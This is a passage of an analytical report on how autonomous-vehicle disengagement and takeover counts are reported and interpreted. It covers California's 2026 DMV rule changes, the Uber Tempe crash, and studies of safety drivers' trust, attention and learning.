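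The disengagement rate rose by a factor of 3.2, which is too large an increase to be chance. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.5 to 4.0 if disengagements occur independently of each other. They may not, because one fault on a route that the cars drive every day can produce dozens of entries, but an increase caused that way would still be a real change in what happened on the road.

The cause of the increase is much harder to identify. The software may have got worse. Nuro may also have moved to busier streets or started testing a new vehicle, as one would expect of a company preparing a new service. The count would also rise, without any change in the car, if Nuro used new safety drivers, told drivers to take over sooner, or reported a wider range of takeovers. Nuro drove 25% fewer miles, and cutting its easiest miles would raise its disengagement rate, but that alone cannot explain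 why the number of disengagements rose from 103 to 244.

The individual entries on the DMV's form could narrow this down a little, but companies did not have to enter the software version or the instructions to drivers, which would help most.

Consumer Watchdog also treated an average as a limit when it claimed in a headline that Nuro could not manage 700 miles without a human taking over. Nuro averaged one disengagement every 646 miles. If the rate were constant, about a third of the stretches between disengagements would be longer than 700 miles. Consumer Watchdog's point about mileage is stronger, since Nuro had tested far less in California than Waymo or Zoox, but the reports exclude testing in other states.

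Taken at face value, the ranking implies that Zoox's system was three times as good as Waymo's. At the time, Waymo was making over a million passenger trips a month in California, but the ranking included none of its deployed driving. Zoox's figure is based on only 20 events, so the 95% confidence interval for its average is wide, at roughly 39,000 to 99,000 miles. The whole interval is above Waymo's figure, so chance does not explain the gap, but differences in routes, drivers or reporting might.

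In its February release, the California DMV repeated that the reports give insight into each company's operations and are not designed for comparing companies. That warning doesn't strictly cover comparing Nuro's results with its own from a year earlier, but the same problem arises if Nuro changed where, how or with whom it tested.

The DMV doesn't seem to have relied on disengagement rates for enforcement either. The California State Assembly paper names only two companies that the DMV acted against, and in both cases the DMV first suspended or revoked a permit after a crash. A Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a sign in 2021, seconds after its automated system had shut down because of a rounding error. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023, and the company allegedly misrepresented the crash to the DMV.

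### What replaced the reports

The California DMV at first planned to collect more disengagement data. Its August 2024 draft would have made the reports monthly and added reporting duties for deployed vehicles, and San Francisco's transport agency welcomed both changes (SFMTA, 2024). The DMV changed its position after public comments in 2025. That December, its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supported replacing disengagement reports entirely, and the new rules became final on 28 April 2026.

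The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the new duties for testing. Three of them cover the ground that disengagement reports used to cover, at least in part:

- Takeovers after a system failure. The company must report each time a test driver took over the driving, or performed the fallback, in response to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". This means a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that stops the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition includes situations in which the system's driving is degraded or inhibited. The fallback is the response to such a failure or to leaving the ODD, either by driving on manually or by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop.
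- Vehicle immobilisations. A vehicle operating without a driver stops in an active traffic lane and cannot carry on, so that somebody has to retrieve it or drive it, either on the spot or remotely.
- Braking events. The automated driving system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and takes at least 3 m/s off the vehicle's speed, on a public road with a speed limit of 35 mph or higher.

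Companies must also report their test miles each month, pass on crash reports in the federal format and forward any notice a police officer issues for a traffic violation. Commercial services have to report less. They report quarterly, on system failures for Level 3 vehicles and on immobilisations for Level 4 or 5 vehicles, and they need not report braking events.

A system failure report is more precise than the old form about when and where an event happened. It gives the time of day, and coordinates to four decimal places, which locate the event to within about ten metres. But the regulation's list of contents no longer includes the vehicle or who initiated the takeover, so analysts may lose the distinction between active and passive disengagements that Lv and colleagues used. Companies must report every such failure, even if a simulation suggests that it would have ended harmlessly, so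 they cannot use their own simulations to remove failures from the count.

The braking threshold is high but not extreme, at about half the acceleration of gravity. A car braking at that rate takes 0.6 seconds to slow by 3 m/s (about 7 mph). The restriction to faster roads matters more, because a company does not have to report a robotaxi braking hard for a pedestrian on a 25 mph street. The DMV chose faster roads because it considered a collision after unexpected braking more likely there. The rule also covers only braking by the automated system. If a safety driver brakes hard because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist, the company does not have to report a braking event, and it has to report the takeover only if it finds that the system had malfunctioned.

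Immobilisation reports can also leave out long stoppages, because under the definition a car that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives on by itself is not immobilised. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The paper gives the power cut as an example of immobilisation, but also notes that the cars eventually completed their trips.

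### When the old duty ended

There may also be a gap between the end of the old reporting duty and the start of the new ones. The DMV's announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says that some provisions applied at once and others would follow in stages, but gives no separate date for the end of disengagement reporting. The old duty probably ended on 28 April, when the new text replaced it. The new reporting duties for testing start 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be 26 August 2026 if they took effect on the day of adoption.

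On that reading, neither system covers late April to late August. Disengagements between December 2025 and April 2026 may also go unreported, because companies no longer have to file the annual report that would have included them.

The first monthly reports of system failures would have been due in mid-September 2026, so by early December companies should have filed three, covering a little over two months of driving. That is too little to show a trend, and the new figures can't extend the old series because they count different events. The public may not see everything in the reports, because companies can mark confidential business information and supply a redacted version, which the DMV may have to release under the state's public records law.

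### The DMV's reasons and the objections

The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules says that the department "no longer considers disengagements the most meaningful metric" of safety performance. Companies had argued that disengagements, immobilisations and system failures all capture similar situations, in which the system stops driving, and that disengagements have the weakest link to safety because safety drivers often take over for routine or discretionary reasons. The DMV agreed, and added that the new reports would avoid burdening companies with events unrelated to safety.

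Two companies had asked for much the same change. Stack AV, which develops automated trucks, wanted the DMV to abolish disengagement reports because they were unreliable indicators of safety. Volvo Autonomous Solutions wanted reports to focus on events relevant to safety.

A public agency and a drivers' group, however, wanted companies to report disengagements. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2025) asked the California DMV to require disengagement rates alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilisations. Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance told the public hearing that Waymo's cars had started out cautious but had recently made illegal turns and failed to yield. He wanted the DMV to keep strong reporting on disengagements and braking. The DMV replied that it had strengthened reporting, because system failures reflect safety-critical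 incidents more accurately than disengagements do.

That reply only partly answers Gruberg. Illegal turns and failures to yield may well be dangerous, but they don't necessarily involve a malfunction. Such a violation would appear in a police notice only if an officer saw it, but a safety driver who prevented one would have had a reason to report a disengagement under the old rule.

Some companies thought the replacement went too far. The truck developer Kodiak called the definition of a system failure vague and warned that it might reproduce or even expand disengagement reporting. Kodiak wanted the DMV to rely mainly on crash reports. The DMV refused, saying that crash reports reveal a problem only after the harm is done and leave out near misses and deteriorating systems.

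Waymo asked the DMV to count only failures that, without an intervention, would probably have ended the trip immediately. The DMV declined this too, because it would have excluded failures that matter for safety but let the trip continue. Nuro wanted the rule to cover only unexpected failures, not planned disengagements or test scenarios.

Companies also disputed the value of the braking data. Daimler Truck argued that hard braking often reflects safe driving. Waymo wanted the data kept confidential because the public might misread them. It also estimated that all the new rules together would cost it millions of dollars over two years. The DMV kept the requirement. It had already narrowed the threshold to reduce reports of harmless braking, and it wanted data on individual events that crash reports cannot supply.

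Edge Case Research, a safety consultancy, suggested a statewide database, modelled on one in aviation, for voluntarily sharing data on hazards and near misses. The DMV saw the value of sharing such data but did not adopt the proposal in this round because it considered the database outside the scope of the rules.

### Who decides what counts as a failure?

The California DMV justifies the change partly by saying that the former reporting covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions". The rule's definition, as quoted in the California State Assembly paper, was narrower and covered only deactivations after a failure or when safety required them. Routine takeovers met neither condition, though a precautionary one might have met the second, depending on how cautious the driver had been.

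The DMV may have been describing what companies actually sent. Uber filed precautionary takeovers, and Zhang and colleagues put many of California's reports in a category for test drivers' discomfort and lack of trust. The DMV may also have been thinking of its abandoned 2024 draft, which had changed the definition, a change that SFCTA (2024) welcomed. But its sentence refers explicitly to the former section of the Code.

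The discrepancy affects how the old figures should be read. If the DMV's reading of the duty is correct, companies that left out routine takeovers reported too little. If the text governs instead, companies that included them reported more than they had to, which made them look worse. Two companies could follow different readings in good faith, and their rates would differ even if their cars performed equally well.

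Under the old definition, a takeover counted if safe operation required it, whether or not anything had malfunctioned, but under the new rule it counts only if it responded to a system failure. The safety driver usually can't tell at the time whether the system has failed, so the company's analysts have to decide afterwards from the recording.

The definition leaves much room for interpretation, as Seegert and colleagues' 30 disengagements in Munich show. The three interface failures and the position drift look like malfunctions on almost any reading, and the six unnecessary interventions do not. The remaining 20 include cases where the car lost track of an object, misread a traffic light or got stuck behind a parked vehicle. An analyst could call these malfunctions, or could say that the software ran as written but was not good enough. The words "degraded or inhibited" in the definition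 support the first view, and "on a sustained basis" supports the second, at least for errors that last a second or two.

The Munich car would therefore have between 4 and 24 reportable takeovers in 236 km, or one every 59 km on the narrow reading and one every 9.8 km on the broad one. The list of causes on the new report does not clarify the boundary, because it includes weather, construction and the actions of other road users, none of which is a malfunction in itself.

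Each of the new reports still begins with a driver's decision to take over, and the company must now also judge whether the system had failed, although the California DMV says the reports focus on "objective, safety-critical events rather than subjective driver actions". The department can ask for up to 30 seconds of sensor data from before a reported failure. To check whether a company is sorting its takeovers fairly, the department would also have to examine the takeovers the company decided not to report.

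Companies have a reason to prefer the narrow reading, because they must submit the previous year's system failures as part of the evidence when they apply to deploy a vehicle or to expand driverless testing. There is no evidence so far that a company has used the narrow reading to keep its count down, but a few months of reports would be unlikely to reveal it.

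## Why do safety drivers take over, and when do they fail to?

A safety driver has to decide whether to take over without knowing what the software will do next. There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the driver takes over and whether the situation needed it.

| | Driver takes over (logged) | Driver does not take over (not logged) |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover needed | Needed and made: the car was about to hit a parked van, and the driver braked in time | Needed and missed: the driver was looking at a phone and did nothing, or acted too late |
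| Takeover not needed | Made without need: the car would have stopped for the van by itself | Rightly withheld: the driver let the car carry on, and it stopped |

A log of takeovers covers only the left-hand column. Suppose a fleet meets N situations that need a takeover, and its drivers miss a share m of them and make u unnecessary takeovers. The log then has N × (1 − m) + u entries. With 100 such situations, 10% of them missed and 25 unnecessary takeovers, the log has 115 entries. If the drivers become less attentive and miss 30%, it has 95. That is 17% fewer, so the fleet seems to have improved even though its software is the same.

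Real events can be hard to place in the table. If a driver grabs the wheel too late to help, the log still records the intervention. The log is equally blank whether a driver looked away while nothing happened or watched carefully and decided not to act.

### When a mismatch becomes a takeover

Drivers may take over without need because they react to unfamiliar driving as well as to danger. Kamaraj and Lee turned this idea into a mathematical model in 2022, and Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, fitted it to takeovers in a driving simulator. In this "evidence accumulation" model, the driver keeps comparing the car's behaviour with what they would have done themselves. The differences add up, and the driver takes over once the total passes a personal threshold. In words:

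distrust now = distrust a moment ago + build-up rate × current mismatch + random noise

In symbols, with time steps of 0.1 seconds:

- E(t) = E(t − 1) + d · U(t) + α · ε(t)
- The driver takes over when E(t) > T.

E is the accumulated evidence against the automation, d the rate at which this driver accumulates it, U the mismatch, ε random noise, α a constant that scales the noise, and T the threshold. The mismatch is a weighted average of three differences, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

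- U(t) = w₁ · G(t) + w₂ · V(t) + w₃ · L(t), with w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

G is the difference between the gap the automation keeps to the car ahead and the gap the driver would keep. V is the same comparison for speed relative to the car ahead, and L is how late the driver will arrive at the current speed.

Without the noise, a driver facing a constant mismatch takes over after (T − E(0)) / (d · U) steps. With a starting value of 5, a threshold of 65, a build-up rate of 1 and a mismatch of 0.2, the driver takes over after 300 steps, or 30 seconds. Doubling the mismatch shortens this to 15 seconds.

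None of these terms measures danger, so the model mainly describes unnecessary takeovers. Because the mismatch can't be negative, the evidence can shrink only through noise, and even a slightly unfamiliar driving style leads to a takeover if the drive is long enough. Real drivers presumably relax after a car has behaved well for a while, but the model doesn't include this effect.

Zhong and colleagues recruited 48 people to drive a simulator at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each person first drove by hand for about three minutes to record their habits. Participants then supervised a conservative and an aggressive version of the automation, both following a car that slowed down and sped up again. They could switch the automation on and off with a button on the steering wheel. They earned a cash bonus if they arrived within three minutes without crashing, and without speeding while driving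 by hand.

Participants took over in 34 of 48 automated drives (71%), 19 times from the conservative version and 15 from the aggressive one. If each of the 48 people took two automated drives, there should have been 96, and the paper does not explain the difference. Takeovers clustered between 30 and 50 seconds into the drive, while the cars were speeding up again. After exclusions, 29 takeovers remained for model fitting.

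The model could reproduce the timing of these takeovers, but it has five free parameters, so the fit is weak evidence that people decide this way. Some of the detailed findings may also be artefacts of the model's mathematics. For instance, drivers who accumulated evidence faster in the fitted model also had higher thresholds. But doubling both the accumulation rate and the distance to the threshold leaves the takeover time unchanged (noise aside), so it is hard to tell from the data whether a driver accumulates evidence quickly towards a high threshold or slowly towards a low one.

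Zhong and colleagues then trained a controller to drive more like a human while keeping traffic smooth. In simulations, it led to over 12% fewer takeovers than the controller from the experiment, and over 30% fewer than another controller based on real automated vehicles. The simulated drivers followed the same accumulation model, so some reduction is unsurprising. But if the result holds on real roads, a developer could lower its intervention count by making the car's driving style more familiar to its safety drivers, whether or not the car became safer.

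### The reasons drivers give

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, also drew on interviews with 103 Tesla users, and quoted their reasons for switching the system off, many of which had little to do with danger. Some people enjoyed driving, or wanted to pull away from a traffic light faster than the software would. Some were in a hurry and found the system too cautious. Others worried about nervous passengers or about annoying the drivers around them. One person switched the system off near a woman with a dog, thinking that the car probably wouldn't hit them but might make an embarrassingly bad turn in front of her.

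Other drivers took over based on a guess about what the car would do. One said of left turns through a gap in oncoming traffic that "sometimes I'm just not willing to find out" whether the car would accelerate properly. Another thought the car would probably get through corners safely but complained that "it doesn't drive like me", which is almost exactly what the accumulation model assumes. Nordhoff and De Winter acknowledge that some of these takeovers may have been unnecessary, because nobody knows what the car would have done.

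Several users also switched the system off when they were tired, because they found supervising it more demanding than driving. A tired safety driver can't easily do the same, because their job is to supervise the system.

The interviews don't show how common each reason is. Nordhoff and De Winter recruited their participants from online Tesla communities, and 91% of the participants were men. The study also covers decisions to leave the system off, not only sudden takeovers.

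*An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (Schwager, Grimm et al., 2024) reports a field study at Porsche that counted the reasons for interventions. Employees borrowed cars with an assistant that controlled speed but not steering for a week of commuting, and recorded a voice note after each intervention to explain it. The final dataset covers 17 drivers, who made 3,335 interventions in 4,334 km and 92.8 hours, or one every 1.7 minutes.

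With each driver weighted equally, drivers made 53.7% of the interventions out of personal preference, in situations the assistant was designed to handle. Another 27.7% were due to the assistant's limits, such as not reacting to red lights or not giving way at junctions. A further 12.3% corrected wrong information, such as a misread speed limit. The rest were accidental, unexplained or miscellaneous.

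In about a fifth of all interventions, drivers took over because they wanted to exceed the speed limit on a straight road. The car was driving within the limit, so these interventions are not evidence that it was unsafe.

The 1.7-minute interval is also shorter than it would be in most other studies, because Schwager and colleagues counted changes to the set speed as interventions. Their drivers intervened every 1.3 km on average, whereas Zhong and colleagues cite another study's estimate of one voluntary takeover every four miles (6.4 km).

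Drivers differed a great deal in how they intervened. Five of the 17 made more than half of the interventions to speed up before a higher limit began, and six made over 80% of those to delay slowing down for a lower one. In a small test fleet, the number of interventions could therefore depend noticeably on who is driving that week. Drivers who intervened more often per minute also tended to be less satisfied with the assistant (rank correlation −0.60), though with 17 people the size of that relationship is uncertain.

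These people were customers and study participants, not trained safety drivers. Schwager and colleagues told their participants to intervene whenever they felt the need, while safety drivers have an employer's instructions and are supposed to give the software a chance to handle situations. Enjoyment and hurry should therefore matter less in a test fleet. Discomfort and anticipated failure probably still matter, as the unnecessary interventions in Munich suggest.

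Uber's procedures distinguished critical takeovers from harmless ones. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a tablet in the car showed two icons for ten seconds whenever an operator ended automated mode. "Critical" was for potentially hazardous situations and "Autonomy" was for the others, which usually involved odd behaviour by the car. International Business Times' *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* describes a similar split in the company's internal statistics for 2017, which tracked miles between all interventions separately from miles between critical ones.

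### Awake but not looking

A driver can react only to what they notice, but the accumulation model assumes that they never look away. In *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles*, Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues (2025) studied where all eight operators of three automated shuttles in Linköping, Sweden, look. The shuttles run at about 13 km/h on a 3.7 km route through a university campus and a suburb.

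The operators rarely reported feeling sleepy. Over two months in 2023, they rated themselves as sleepy (at least 7 on a nine-point scale) only about 1% of the time, although they had slept less than six hours before about 27% of their shifts. In a 2021 test during a single shift, their ratings rose by roughly one point for every 50 minutes of driving but never went above 7.

In the 2021 test, however, the operators often did not look where they needed to. They wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hour of the shift. The researchers had defined in advance where an operator needed to look at six places on the route. At a give-way junction, for example, an operator needed to look in every direction from which traffic could come. The operators missed 21% of the necessary glances to the left, 38% to the right and 58% to the rear.

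The operators spent 5% of the time looking at the shuttle's display, which shows what the vehicle has detected. Ahlström and colleagues considered this reasonable, because it lets operators anticipate hard braking and slow down by hand first. But the display won't show a hazard that the shuttle has failed to detect. The operators also looked at their phones for 3% of the time, mostly at one bus stop, which suggests they chose a moment when they thought they could safely look away.

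The missed glances recorded by Ahlström and colleagues don't show that operators failed to intervene when needed. Nothing went wrong during the recorded drives, and eye trackers can't measure what people notice in their peripheral vision. The researchers mention anecdotal reports from other days of shuttles running red lights and hitting obstacles hard enough to dislodge sensors. They infer that operators sometimes fail to step in, but they give no count of such events.

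Ahlström and colleagues call their Linköping results a best case because the employer had picked the operators for their health and dedication, and the operators could take short breaks when they needed them. Longer shifts might well make operators sleepier, but the missed glances suggest that rest alone would not keep them attentive.

### The crash in Tempe

The NTSB used the car's data and a camera facing the driver to reconstruct the missed intervention in Tempe almost second by second. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk, as Uber's Volvo approached at about 44 mph.

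| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", and predicts that she will stay out of the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 s | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
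| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Automated mode ends | Starts to steer left |
| 0.7 s after impact | Off | Brakes |

Whenever the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or moving along the next lane. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The system did not alert the driver when the one-second pause in braking began, because Uber relied on the driver to notice the danger.

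The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. The safety driver's account was streaming a television show to her phone throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the console. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but this was inconsistent with the tablet's data.

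An intervention log would not have shown this. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert and announced that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, labelled the event on the tablet and switched the system back on after another ten seconds. Because she was responding to an alert, this doesn't show that she had been watching the road, even though it looks like good supervision.

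About four minutes before that alert, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. A car at the 45 mph limit travels more than 500 metres in that time, but there was no crash on that occasion.

The crash itself would have been logged as a disengagement, because the safety driver turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. An analyst who sorted disengagements only by who started them would have classed it as active, along with takeovers that prevented crashes.

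Her longer record contained no warning signs either. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, or about 820 miles at 11.2 miles a lap. Uber had never reprimanded her and had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

Her supervisors could have learned more from the camera facing the driver, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. Uber rarely reviewed operators' recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. With so few checks, the true number may have been much higher.

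Uber's fleet-wide intervention rate was a warning about the car rather than the safety driver. 12 News, a Phoenix television station, relayed a New York Times report that Uber's cars were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. Waymo reported about 5,600 miles per intervention in California. The two companies may have counted different events, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 400-fold gap.

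In 2017, Uber's cars needed an intervention in every mile, according to International Business Times. If both figures cover the same kind of intervention, the rate could have improved considerably by the time of the crash, and the trend may have looked encouraging.

In BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith said a company would want far better figures than Uber's before removing its safety drivers. Uber kept its safety drivers but removed the second operator that autumn despite some employees' safety concerns, Fortune (2018) reported.

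The NTSB concluded that the driver's long distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people who have come to rely on an automated system monitor it poorly. It cited research showing that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Rarity explains the Tempe crash only in part, because at 13 miles or less per intervention, an operator would have had to step in nearly once a lap. But dangerous failures may have been much rarer, and a driver who knew the route may have thought she knew where the car needed help.

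The second operator could have spotted the hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. The second operator had also labelled events on a laptop. When Uber gave this task to the driver, she sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, so recording interventions left her less attention for noticing when to take over.

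## How does experience change when operators intervene?

Safety drivers decide when to take over based partly on what they expect the car to do, and they revise that expectation with every shift. A fleet's intervention count can therefore change even when its software has not. This is known as a learning effect, but the term covers at least four changes in the operator, which have different consequences for safety.

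| What changes | Intervention count | Actual risk | Trace in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-judged trust: the operator stops taking over when the car is coping | Falls | Roughly unchanged | Unnecessary takeovers become rarer, while needed ones stay as frequent |
| Anticipation: the operator takes manual control before a known trouble spot | Rises or falls, depending on whether planned takeovers count | Falls at that spot | Takeovers bunch at the same place, with no fault just before them |
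| Tolerance: the operator lets poor driving run because it has ended well so far | Falls | Rises | The recording shows the same errors without a takeover, and the remaining takeovers come later |
| Complacency: the operator watches less closely | Falls | Rises | Little in the vehicle's data, though a camera would show eyes off the road |

Most of the evidence on these changes comes from interviews, in which operators describe several of them at once.

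### Learning to leave the bus alone

Flower and colleagues interviewed the six drivers of the British minibus twice in 2023, towards the end of a five-week service around a business park and about four weeks into a longer service to a railway station. Several had been frightened at the start. One was so alarmed by the bus's acceleration that he took control at every junction and roundabout. The trainer encouraged the drivers to relax and override the system less often. By the second round of interviews, all six trusted the bus more and said they intervened less for safety reasons.

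The drivers' estimates imply a steep fall in takeovers from the first service to the second. On the first, three of the drivers said they had needed to take over two to four times per run of about 12 minutes, which is 10 to 20 times an hour. On the second, one driver said the bus failed to cope once or twice per round trip of about 40 minutes, which is 1.5 to 3 times an hour. But these figures are recollections, and the second probably leaves out takeovers made for comfort.

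Better-judged trust can explain only part of the fall, because the bus had also improved. Its developer had responded to the drivers' complaints, the software could now handle a set of traffic lights on the faster road, and trouble with left turns no longer came up in the interviews. The route had also changed. To isolate the effect of trust, an analyst would have to know which takeovers had been needed. In Munich, for example, a safety driver who learned to avoid every unnecessary intervention would have cut the count by 20%, even if the car had stayed the same.

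Experience probably never removes all unnecessary takeovers. Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies who had done the job for between six months and five and a half years. Twenty-one of them preferred to take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be correct. One said he would still overrule the car even after many cases in which it had been right and he had been wrong.

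New operators who expect too much of the system can also intervene more at first, as they learn how far to trust it. One of the Chinese drivers had believed the publicity about self-driving cars until training, when he found that he "just couldn't relax and trust it to drive itself".

### Taking over before the trouble spot

By the second service, the minibus drivers knew where the bus tended to brake harshly or swerve, and they often took over just before it got there. They did this mostly with passengers on board or in heavy traffic, to keep the ride comfortable and avoid delaying people. When the bus was empty and the road quiet, they were willing to let it drive almost the whole route. The same driver and software could therefore produce quite different takeover counts at eight in the morning and at two in the afternoon.

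Anticipating problems can raise or lower an operator's intervention count. Suppose a bus passes a bend ten times a day and brakes harshly on four of those passes. A new operator who takes over after each harsh stop has four interventions. An experienced one who takes over before the bend every time has ten, or none if the analyst excludes planned takeovers. Passengers are better off with the experienced operator, but the log then contains no harsh braking at the bend, so the developer can't tell from it whether an update has fixed the problem.

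*Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) cites the social scientist Jack Stilgoe for the general point that human workarounds can hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators. It describes early takeovers by safety drivers as one such workaround. Location data can reveal some of these takeovers, since repeated takeovers at one spot with no preceding fault suggest that operators expect a fault there.

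A single fright can create such a habit. On the first day of the British trial, the bus crept forward at a T-junction and its driver took control. He was still nervous about that junction when interviewed months later, on the second service. If the developer had fixed the fault in the meantime, the driver's caution could have kept the junction on a list of trouble spots. One of the Chinese safety drivers described learning in a similar way. His company had told him that the radar often missed low objects, but he found it hard to act on this until an obstacle startled him.

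Software updates can make this knowledge out of date. According to *Work with AI and Work for AI*, safety drivers had to relearn how the car behaved after each update or hardware change, and engineers usually told them only roughly what had changed. An operator who becomes wary after an update will take over more often for a while, even if the new version is better. As the wariness fades, interventions fall, and the developer may attribute the drop to the software. An operator may also keep trusting the car in a place that the old version handled well and the new one does not, which is more dangerous than being too wary.

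### Letting it run because it usually works out

Some of the minibus drivers learned to wait before taking control. One told Flower and colleagues that when the bus veered off course, he did not intervene until it started to cross the white line. If it came out of a junction on the wrong side of the road and nothing was coming, he let it "settle itself". Another said that when the bus mounted the kerb at a roundabout on the day of his interview, he did not take control at once because it "usually corrects itself". Officially, the trial still had no safety incidents or near misses.

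Tolerance is hard to distinguish from better-judged trust, because the operator waits in both cases. Another driver reflected that the bus had never hit the kerb in automated mode, perhaps because he and his colleagues had always taken over first. In the last week of the first service he stopped intervening, and the bus didn't touch the kerb. He learned that his earlier takeovers had been unnecessary, but he could find this out only by risking a collision.

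Whether waiting was reasonable depends on how often the bus would fail, and an operator's own experience is a small sample. If a bus has drifted towards the kerb 20 times and recovered every time, the chance that the next drift ends badly could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That risk may be acceptable if the result would be a scraped tyre at 20 mph, but not if it would be a collision with an oncoming lorry.

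Waiting also reduces the time available for recovery. In naturalistic data from customers' cars, Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Among takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. An operator who has learned to intervene a second later therefore has to expect the gap to keep shrinking for a while after intervening.

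To detect tolerance, an analyst would have to search the full recordings for the error itself, such as a wheel crossing the white line, and check how often a takeover followed. If the errors are as common as before but takeovers have become rarer, the drop in takeovers is due to a change in the operators rather than in the bus.

Operators may also become more tolerant because their employer asks them to. One Chinese safety driver's company wanted its drivers to be "less sensitive to takeovers" so that it could see how the car reacted. Another driver's manager insisted on a prompt takeover whenever something felt wrong. A change in such instructions could easily look like the effect of experience, or cancel it out. (Operators who deliberately hold back or leave things out are a separate problem.)

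### Watching less closely

Unlike a tolerant operator, a complacent one has not decided to wait and may not have seen the problem. The clearest evidence that complacency grows with experience comes from customers who use driver assistance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers for a month as they got used to such systems. The volunteers took both hands off the wheel and fiddled with electronics more often as they came to trust the automation, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*.

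This change doesn't always take weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial of Pilot Assist, a partial automation system. Two of the three groups changed as expected between the first period and the second. The third group often drove hands-free and handled distracting devices from the start, which the researchers had not expected. They suggested that these drivers had spent much of their time on roads where the system performed well.

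Strayer, Tsogtbaatar and colleagues observed drivers for six to eight weeks and found that the car warned them more often as they continued using the system. The drivers may have become less attentive, but they may also have begun using the system in harder conditions.

Safety drivers have training, supervision and a job to lose, so these effects may not be the same size for them. Of the 26 in the Chinese interviews, 24 said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving, and some felt that their focus improved over a long drive. They usually drove for no more than an hour at a time, which may have helped. But Chu and colleagues warned that their interviewees might not have wanted to admit to lapses. The British drivers also reported no trouble concentrating, and the Linköping shuttle operators probably would too, despite their missed glances.

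Experience can also make people better at taking over. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), 104 people made 304 takeover attempts in a simulator. Those who had handled such transitions before and were familiar with automated vehicles had a lower risk of an unsafe takeover, meaning one with a long reaction time. A count of takeovers doesn't show this benefit, because it treats fast and slow ones the same. With experience, a safety driver could easily become quicker to act but also less likely to be watching the road.

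### What is known about months of service

No published study seems to have tracked how often safety drivers take over as they gain experience. The Chinese interviews cover years of work but include no takeover counts. One driver said it took him about a year to get to know the car well, whereas a minibus driver felt comfortable after two or three weeks (four to six working days). A fixed route around a business park is much easier to learn than a city, which may explain the difference.

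Comparing new and experienced operators at a single point in time would not isolate the effect of experience either. Schrank and colleagues interviewed nine shuttle operators at three sites around Hamburg. The operators had between 6 and 40 months of experience, with averages of 6 months at one site, 8 at another and 29 at the third. The sites also had different shuttles and tasks, so a difference in takeovers between them could come from experience, the shuttle or the task.

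The operators who stay are also a selected group. One Chinese safety driver recalled that about half of his training group had failed the exams, and 9 of the 26 interviewees had left their jobs by the time of the interview. If anxious operators tend to leave early, those who remain will take over less often on average, even if no individual's behaviour has changed.

Companies that test automated vehicles could probably answer the question from their own records, by matching takeovers to shift rosters and software versions.

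### The learning curve at Vay

The best measured learning curve comes from remote driving, where the safety driver supervises a remote human driver. Hans and Adamy followed 25 remote drivers, aged 22 to 44, at Vay in Las Vegas from August 2023 to December 2024. All had finished the company's standard training. The study covers up to a total of 800 km of driving per person, divided into three levels of experience.

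| Remote driver's experience | Drivers contributing | Distance | Time | Average speed per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 200 km | 25 | 4,133 km | 220 hours | 18.0 km/h |
| 200 to 500 km | 18 | 5,494 km | 236 hours | 22.6 km/h |
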